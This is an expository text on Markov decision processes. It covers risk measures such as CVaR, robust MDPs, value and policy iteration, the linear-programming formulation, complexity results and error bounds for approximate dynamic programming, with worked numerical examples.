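Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Under this criterion, the best choice can depend on costs already paid. Suppose an owner first pays 0 or 6 with equal probability. The owner then chooses between a safe cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. All amounts are present values, and α is 1/2.

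| After paying 0 | After paying 6 | Expected cost | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Gamble | Safe | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Safe | Gamble | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The best plan depends on the first payment, even though that payment has no effect on what the owner can do next. After paying 6, the owner is already in the worst half of outcomes, so only the average matters, and the gamble is cheaper on average. After paying 0, the safe option keeps the total at 4 and out of the worst half. Tossing a coin instead of remembering the payment doesn't bring the CVaR below 10, because the CVaR of a mixture of two plans is at least as high as the lower of the two plans' CVaRs.

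The proof breaks where it separates past costs from future ones. To restore it, write CVaR as

min over η of { η + E[(Z − η)⁺]/α },

where x⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For a fixed η, the task is to minimise the expected excess over a threshold. If the current threshold is y and the controller pays c now, then Z = c + βZ', and

(Z − y)⁺ = β (Z' − (y−c)/β)⁺.

The remaining problem has the same form with the threshold (y−c)/β, so the controller needs to track only the pair (s,y). The number y combines the cost so far with the date, so the controller doesn't need to store either one separately. In a finite problem, some stationary rule for (s,y) is optimal for each η. Minimising over η then gives the starting threshold. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this approach in 2011, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz extended it to a broader family of risk measures.

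Another approach records a risk level instead of a cost. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives a formula that does this for entropic value at risk, a related measure. The formula takes the worst weighted average of the risks after each possible outcome, with a separate risk level for each outcome. Evaluating a fixed policy only requires finding the worst weights and levels. Choosing a policy step by step also requires swapping the order in which the policy and the weights and levels are chosen, which can change the answer.

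### Unknown transition probabilities

In a robust MDP the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. The controller knows only a set of possible values and wants the policy with the lowest worst-case cost over that set. Suppose the machine's chance of wearing out in a period could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, instead of exactly 0.2. If it is 0.3, always repairing costs 23.31 starting from worn, while always running still costs 20. A cautious owner therefore never repairs. No policy can guarantee a cost below 20, however much it learns, because 20 is the lowest possible cost when the true chance is 0.3.

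This argument works whenever one member of the set is bad enough that even a controller told which member it faces could not beat the guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that such a member exists if the set is compact, convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and rectangular (the probabilities in one state place no restriction on those in another). Some stationary policy is then optimal among all policies, but it may have to randomise.

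One of Grand-Clément's examples shows why. A controller with β = 1/2 keeps trying until one attempt succeeds. Method 1 succeeds with probability p and earns 1, and method 2 succeeds with probability 1−p and earns 2. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, always using the same method guarantees nothing, because that method may never work. Choosing method 1 with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, in every period guarantees 0.845. This is the best possible guarantee, because no policy earns more than 0.845 when p is also √3 − 1.

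Now suppose that p is either 0 or 1. The set is still rectangular but no longer convex. The best stationary policy still guarantees 0.845, but a controller with memory can try method 1 once and, if it fails, switch to method 2. This earns 1 immediately if p = 1, and 2 one period later if p = 0, which is also worth 1 after discounting. One failure reveals p, whereas with p = 0.73 the controller would gain nothing from learning it. The robust Bellman equation still has a unique solution in the non-convex case, but it gives only the best guarantee among stationary policies. The proof fails at the step showing that no other policy does better.

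Rectangularity matters when one unknown number affects several states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a high value of the unknown number p hurts the controller in one state and helps in another. The controller should take the first action in the second state if the process is certain to start there. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, the controller should instead toss a coin to choose the action in the second state. This raises the guarantee from 0 to 1/4 because gains in one state then offset losses in the other. So no policy, even one that uses the past, is optimal for every distribution over starting states.

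A modeller can always make the set rectangular by letting the probabilities vary separately in each state. This makes the problem easier to solve but guards against combinations of probabilities that can't occur, so the guarantee may be too pessimistic. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

If the modeller can put probabilities on the candidate models and chooses to minimise the average cost over them, a stationary rule becomes optimal again. The true model is then a hidden part of the state that never changes, and the controller adds its belief about that model to the visible state. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the controller should try method 2 first and switch if it fails. This earns 1.25 on average but guarantees only 0.5, while trying method 1 first earns 1 on average.

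## How is the stationary policy computed, and how good is an approximate one?

The contraction and monotonicity of the Bellman operator T give us methods for finding J* and an optimal stationary policy. Value iteration converges to J*, while policy iteration and linear programming find it exactly. All three require the costs and transition probabilities. If a controller has to estimate the probabilities, or can store J only approximately, the resulting policy may cost more than J*, and the proofs below bound the difference.

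### Value iteration

Value iteration applies T repeatedly, starting from any bounded function. Since T is a contraction, each step multiplies the distance to J* by at most β. The steps for the machine at β = 0.9, starting from J = 0, are as follows.

| Steps | Good | Worn | Greedy action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Run |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Run |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3.8 | Run |
| 3 | 0.943 | 5.42 | Run |
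| 9 | 5.48 | 12.25 | Repair |
| 10 | 6.15 | 12.93 | Repair |
| Limit | 12.20 | 18.98 | Repair |

After nine steps the greedy policy is already optimal, although J is still too low by 6.7. Someone who doesn't know J* needs a test for when to stop, and Grand-Clément gives a simple one. If TJ and J differ by at most ε(1−β) in every state, then J is within ε of J*. This follows from the proof of Banach's theorem, which shows that if the first step has length D, the limit is at most D/(1−β) from the starting point.

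The largest change between steps 9 and 10 is 0.681, so the test shows only that J is within 6.81 of J* after nine steps.

A sharper test uses the smallest change as well. Let a be the smallest value of TJ − J in any state and b the largest. Since TJ ≤ J + b, Blackwell's two conditions give T²J ≤ TJ + βb, then T³J ≤ T²J + β²b, and so on. Adding up these steps, and doing the same with a, gives

TJ + βa/(1−β) ≤ J* ≤ TJ + βb/(1−β).

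If μ is greedy for J, then T_μJ = TJ, so J_μ lies between the same two bounds. Therefore μ costs at most β(b−a)/(1−β) more than J*. For the machine, a = 0.671 and b = 0.681 at this point, so the optimal cost from the worn state lies between 18.97 and 19.06, and the greedy policy costs at most 0.09 more than the optimum. The test works well here because J is too low by almost the same amount in both states, and a constant error doesn't affect the choice of action.

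The number of steps value iteration needs grows quickly as β approaches one. To guarantee that the error falls by a factor of a thousand, it needs 66 steps at β = 0.9, 688 at β = 0.99 and 6,905 at β = 0.999. The number of steps is roughly 6.9/(1−β), so it about doubles when the interest rate is halved.

In a finite problem with rational data, value iteration also identifies an exactly optimal policy within a number of steps that one can calculate in advance. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* derives this from a known upper limit on the denominators of the values of J*, which are fractions. The cost of a suboptimal action therefore exceeds that of the best action by at least a known amount, and the earlier turnpike argument then gives the number of steps. For the machine, this bound is 193 steps, although value iteration actually takes nine.

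The bound depends on how many digits the data have, and the true number of steps can too. Running and repairing are equally good when a repair costs 59/7, or 8.428571…. If the cost is slightly lower, at 8.428, the greedy policy first repairs after 29 steps, and at 8.42857 it first repairs after 47. Each extra digit of agreement with 59/7 adds about seven steps.

### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration starts with a stationary policy μ and calculates its exact cost J_μ by solving the linear equations J = T_μJ. It then switches to a policy that is greedy for J_μ, keeping the old action in any state where it is still among the best, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

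The method can start with the policy "never repair". As calculated earlier, repairing a worn machine once and then returning to this policy costs 19.57 instead of 20, so the greedy policy is to repair. The cost of always repairing solves the Bellman equation, so the method stops after one change. It also needs only one change when a repair costs 8.428 or 8.42857.

To see why the method works, let μ' be greedy for J_μ. Then

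T_μ'J_μ = TJ_μ ≤ T_μJ_μ = J_μ.

T_μ' is monotone, so applying it repeatedly preserves the inequality, and the left-hand side converges to J_μ'. Hence J_μ' ≤ TJ_μ ≤ J_μ, and the new policy is at least as good from every state. If both policies have the same cost from every state, then J_μ = TJ_μ, so J_μ solves the Bellman equation and μ is optimal. Otherwise the new policy has a lower cost from at least one state, so the method can never return to an earlier policy. A finite problem has finitely many stationary policies, so the method must stop.

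Since J_μ' ≤ TJ_μ, each change of policy reduces the distance to J* at least as much as one step of value iteration would. The reduction is usually much larger, because policy iteration is a form of Newton's method. For the machine, solving the Bellman equation reduces to finding the zero of max{0.1w − 2, 59w/140 − 8}, where w is the cost from the worn state. This function is the maximum of two straight lines, one for each action. At w = 20 the line for repairing is higher, so Newton's method moves to that line's zero, w = 1120/59, which is the cost of always repairing.

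A step of policy iteration takes more computation than a step of value iteration because it also solves a system of linear equations, one per state. Modified policy iteration avoids solving this system by applying T_μ a few times to approximate J_μ.

A simpler version changes the action in only one state at a time. Grand-Clément notes that if a policy isn't optimal from every state, changing the action in some state always lowers the cost from that state without raising it from any other. But the change may not lower the cost from the state where the process starts. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the reward from the starting state stays at zero until the controller corrects its actions in two states. The method therefore compares costs from every state, including those the process may never visit.

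### The linear programme

J* is also the largest function that satisfies J ≤ TJ, as an earlier section showed. Writing g and w for the costs from good and worn, we can therefore solve the machine by maximising g + w subject to

g ≤ 0.72g + 0.18w, w ≤ 2 + 0.9w and w ≤ 8 + 0.9g.

The solution is again g = 720/59 and w = 1120/59. At this solution, the constraint for repairing holds with equality and the constraint for running has slack of about 0.10, so the optimal policy is to repair.

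The simplex method solves linear programmes by moving from one corner of the feasible region to a neighbouring one. In the linear programme whose variables are discounted visits, each corner corresponds to a deterministic stationary policy, and a simplex step changes the action in one state. Policy iteration can change the actions in many states at once, and Grand-Clément describes it as a "block simplex" method. Grand-Clément knows of no linear programme whose variables are the action probabilities, although that would be the most natural formulation.

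### How many changes of policy?

Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 stationary policies, and the argument above shows only that policy iteration never visits one twice. A much better bound follows from the earlier identity

J_μ(s) = J*(s) + E[ Σ β^t Δ(s_t,μ(s_t)) ],

where Δ(s,a) is the extra cost of taking action a once in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The proof is essentially one that Bruno Scherrer published in 2016.

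Suppose policy iteration has reached a policy μ_0 that isn't optimal. Let D be the largest value of Δ(s,μ_0(s)), and let s_0 be a state where it occurs. Each period adds at most D to the excess cost, so μ_0 costs at most D/(1−β) more than J* from any state. After k more policy changes, the excess is at most β^k D/(1−β). Once β^k < 1−β, the excess is less than D. But any policy that takes μ_0's action in s_0 adds at least D in the first period when it starts from s_0. So policy iteration has dropped that action in s_0 by then, and it never takes it there again.

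At β = 0.9 the condition holds for k = 22, so every 22 changes eliminate at least one more state-action pair. With N states and K pairs in total, at most K − N pairs can be eliminated, because each state keeps an optimal action. Policy iteration therefore makes at most 22(K − N) changes. For ten states with three actions each, this bound is 440, whatever the costs and transition probabilities are.

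An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons it performs is at most a polynomial in the number of input numbers, however many digits they have. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adds the usual condition that the numbers must not grow too long during the calculation. For MDPs with a fixed discount factor, Yinyu Ye gave a strongly polynomial interior point method in 2005 and proved in 2011 that policy iteration is also strongly polynomial. Value iteration is not strongly polynomial, as the near-tie in the price of repairs shows.

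Several researchers have since extended Ye's theorem at fixed β. According to *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026), it also holds for two-player games in which one player acts at a time. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves it for robust problems in which each transition probability may differ from its estimate by a limited amount, separately for each state and action. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers other limits on the error, such as a limit on its total over all next states, and gives a strongly polynomial method for the corresponding games.

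### When the discount factor is part of the input

About ln(1/(1−β))/(1−β) changes are enough to eliminate one pair, which is 459 at β = 0.99 and 6,905 at β = 0.999. If β is part of the input, the bound is exponential in the input's length, because each additional 9 in β adds one digit to the input but multiplies the bound by more than ten.

This limitation belongs to policy iteration itself, not only to the proof. In 2012 Romain Hollanders and colleagues constructed discounted problems with random transitions on which Howard's policy iteration takes exponentially many steps. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this can happen even when every action leads to a known next state and no state has more than two actions. In their construction, policy iteration works as a binary counter. Groups of states represent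 the digits, and auxiliary states detect when all lower digits are 1, so that the next digit has to change. A 20-digit counter uses 2,369 states, and policy iteration goes through about a million policies. The discount factor β is extremely close to one, with 1−β below 4^(−N) for N states.

The difficulty can arise even with small rewards. Zhong and Ye give other deterministic problems, with whole-number rewards between 0 and 88, on which the number of steps still grows faster than any power of N.

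Howard's method is slow on these problems because it switches every state to its best action at once, using costs that the other switches will change. Dantzig's rule, from the simplex method, makes only the switch with the largest immediate improvement and then recalculates the costs. Ian Post and Ye had already proved that this rule is strongly polynomial for deterministic discounted problems, whatever the discount factor, and Zhong and Ye call the difference between the two methods a "price" of algorithmic anarchy.

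Adding a little random noise to the data often removes such artificial worst cases. The paper on smoothed complexity obtains polynomial running times for deterministic discounted games with noisy data. But it also cites a 2023 result that policy iteration can still take more than polynomial time on noisy MDPs with random transitions.

It remained open whether any other algorithm could be strongly polynomial for all MDPs when β is part of the input. A discounted MDP is a linear programme with one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair, so a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would solve every discounted MDP in strongly polynomial time. In October 2026, Dadush and colleagues still described finding such an algorithm as an outstanding open question. They also recalled that standard interior point methods, which follow a central path through the feasible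 region, cannot be strongly polynomial for linear programmes in general.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI settled the question on 24 November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Each coefficient βP(s'|s,a) in the linear program for a discounted MDP takes one multiplication to compute, so the algorithm solves these MDPs in strongly polynomial time for every β below one, including when β is part of the input. Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games with perfect information.

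OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day. The conjecture said that the number of steps needed to get between any two corners of a polytope is at most polynomial in its dimension and number of sides. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that a simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't be polynomial for all linear programmes. The disproof doesn't affect MDPs. If every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, changing the action in one state moves to a neighbouring corner, so any two policies are at most N steps apart. The difficulty for a simplex method is finding a short route when the optimal policy isn't known in advance.

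### The loss from an approximate J

Suppose that J is within ε of J* in every state, and that μ is greedy for J. In each state, compare μ's action with an optimal one. Under J, the action that μ chooses looks at least as cheap. Replacing J by J* changes the total for each action by at most βε, so the chosen action can be worse by at most 2βε. In other words, Δ(s,μ(s)) ≤ 2βε in every state. Adding up this extra cost over all periods gives

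J_μ(s) ≤ J*(s) + 2βε/(1−β).

At β = 0.9 the loss is at most 18ε, and at β = 0.99 at most 198ε.

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a controller in state 1 can either stay there at a cost of 2βε per period or move for free to state 2, where everything is free. Then J* is zero in both states. If J is too low by ε in state 1 and too high by ε in state 2, staying appears to cost 2βε − βε = βε, and moving also appears to cost βε. Under the greedy policy, the controller may therefore stay in state 1 forever, at a total discounted cost of 2βε/(1−β).

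In a finite problem, any J close enough to J* gives an optimal policy, as the turnpike argument showed. For the machine, any J within 0.056 of J* in both states gives the optimal policy.

### When the probabilities are unknown

A controller who doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from observations and then solve the estimated problem. If the wear probability is q instead of 0.2, repairing a worn machine at β = 0.9 is worthwhile exactly when q is below 2/9, or about 0.222, so the owner needs a fairly precise estimate of q to choose correctly. If the true value is 0.2, an owner who has watched a good machine for 100 periods has about a one-in-four chance of estimating q above 2/9 and wrongly deciding never to repair. After about 1,300 periods the chance is about 2%.

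For general problems, suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that a simulator can draw the next state for any chosen state and action. We can draw m samples for each of the K state-action pairs, use the observed frequencies as probabilities, and solve the estimated problem to approximate J*. Since J* lies between 0 and 1/(1−β), its average over m samples is typically wrong by at most about 1/((1−β)√m). This is the error in one application of the Bellman operator to J*. By the first stopping test, applied to the estimated problem, the error in the solution is at most 1/(1−β) times as large. So m has to be of order 1/((1−β)⁴ε²) for an accuracy of ε.

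This estimate is too pessimistic by a factor of 1/(1−β). The total discounted cost lies between 0 and 1/(1−β), so its standard deviation can't exceed that order of magnitude. But its variance is a discounted sum of the variances that arise at each transition. If these are similar in every period, the standard deviation of J* at the next state is only of order 1/√(1−β), not 1/(1−β). Using this smaller number gives a total of order

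K/((1−β)³ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen proved in 2013 that no method can do better than this in general, and that solving the estimated problem achieves it when ε is small. Gen Li and colleagues showed in 2020 that this many samples are also enough to find an ε-optimal policy for every ε up to 1/(1−β). Only the logarithmic factors leave room for improvement.

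With ten states, three actions, β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At β = 0.99 it gives 3 billion for the same ε. But total costs can be ten times as large at β = 0.99, and if ε is also raised tenfold, to 1, the formula gives 30 million.

These counts assume that the simulator can start from any state. A reinforcement learning program often gets data only from the states that its own actions lead to, and updates its estimates one transition at a time. Rawat observes that this lets it handle problems too large for a full sweep through the states, but that its guaranteed rate of convergence is slower than the geometric rate of value iteration. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matches or beats learning from samples wherever it is feasible.

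### Errors at every iteration

In a very large problem a computer can't store a separate number for each state, so it approximates J, for example with a neural network. Each step of value iteration then introduces a new error. Write

J_k = TJ_{k−1} + e_k, with |e_k(s)| ≤ ε in every state.

The contraction gives ‖J_k − J*‖ ≤ β‖J_{k−1} − J*‖ + ε. As k grows, the effect of the starting function disappears, but J_k may remain as far as ε + βε + β²ε + … = ε/(1−β) from J*. A greedy policy turns an error of this size into a loss of up to

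2βε/(1−β)²,

which is 180ε at β = 0.9. One factor of 1/(1−β) comes from errors that build up during the calculation, and the other from repeating a bad action in every period. The same bound holds for policy iteration when each calculation of J_μ has an error of up to ε.

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, showed that value iteration can come arbitrarily close to this bound, which many researchers had believed was too pessimistic. They used an example that Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis had already given for policy iteration. Stated with costs instead of rewards, the example has states 1, 2, 3, …, and state 1 has zero cost. In any other state i, the controller can move to i−1 at zero cost or stay at a cost of 2ε(β − β^i)/(1−β). Moving is always best, so J* is zero.

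If the iteration starts from J = 0 and the error at step k is +ε in state k and −ε in state k+1, then after k steps the estimated cost is too high by (1−β^k)ε/(1−β) in state k and too low by the same amount in state k+1. Moving and staying therefore appear equally good in state k+1, and the greedy policy may stay there forever, at a cost that approaches 2βε/(1−β)² as k grows. In every other state, the greedy policy correctly moves.

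### A periodic policy does better

Each policy in this example makes a mistake in a different state. Scherrer and Lesner's remedy is to cycle through several of the policies instead of following the latest one forever. Let μ_k be greedy for J_{k−1}. The controller follows μ_k in the first period, μ_{k−1} in the second, and so on back through the last m policies, and then starts again with μ_k.

In the example, suppose the controller loops through all the policies and starts in the one state where the latest policy stays. The controller incurs the cost of staying once. The next policy's mistake is one state lower, so that policy moves the controller on, as do all the earlier ones. The total cost is just under 18ε at β = 0.9, while staying forever costs nearly 180ε.

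The method works in general because J_k is roughly the cost of following μ_k, then μ_{k−1}, then μ_{k−2} and so on, rather than the cost of following μ_k forever. Since TJ_{k−1} = T_{μ_k}J_{k−1}, each step of value iteration adds one period under a new policy before the earlier periods. For a long loop, TJ_{k−1} is within about βε/(1−β) of the loop's true cost, because the error from each earlier step is discounted by another factor of β. By the contraction property, TJ_{k−1} is also within about βε/(1−β) of J*, so the loss is at most about 2βε/(1−β).

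For a loop of m policies, the bound as k grows is

2βε/((1−β)(1−β^m)).

| Policies in the loop | Bound at β = 0.9 | Bound at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stationary) | 180ε | 19,800ε |
| 2 | 95ε | 9,950ε |
| 10 | 27.6ε | 2,071ε |
| 50 | 18.1ε | 501ε |
| No limit | 18ε | 198ε |

The controller needs more memory, because it has to store m policies and keep track of its place in the loop. Value iteration needs no change, since it already produces all the policies. For policy iteration, Scherrer and Lesner calculate the cost of the loop at each step instead of the cost of the latest policy. If the loop includes every policy since the start, successive loops may get worse even when there are no errors. If the loop has a fixed length and there are no errors, the new loop is guaranteed only to cost no more than the previous loop would if the controller entered that loop at its oldest policy.

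*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) concluded that finding a nearly optimal non-stationary policy is no harder than approximating the cost of one fixed policy. Even for a fixed policy, repeated errors of size ε leave an uncertainty of ε/(1−β) in the cost.

The bounds of 180ε and 18ε are consistent with the theorem that an optimal stationary policy exists, because they apply to the policies that an inexact calculation finds. In the example, the best stationary policy always moves and has zero cost, and no loop can have a lower cost.

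For any loop, one can construct a stationary policy that is at least as good. Let V(s) be the lowest cost from state s over all the points at which the controller could enter the loop. Entering at the best point for s achieves V(s), and after one step the remaining cost is at least the value of V at the next state. So TV ≤ V, and by the argument for policy iteration, a stationary policy that is greedy for V costs at most V. But this construction needs the exact cost of the loop from every entry point, and a controller that could calculate those costs exactly wouldn't have had the errors.
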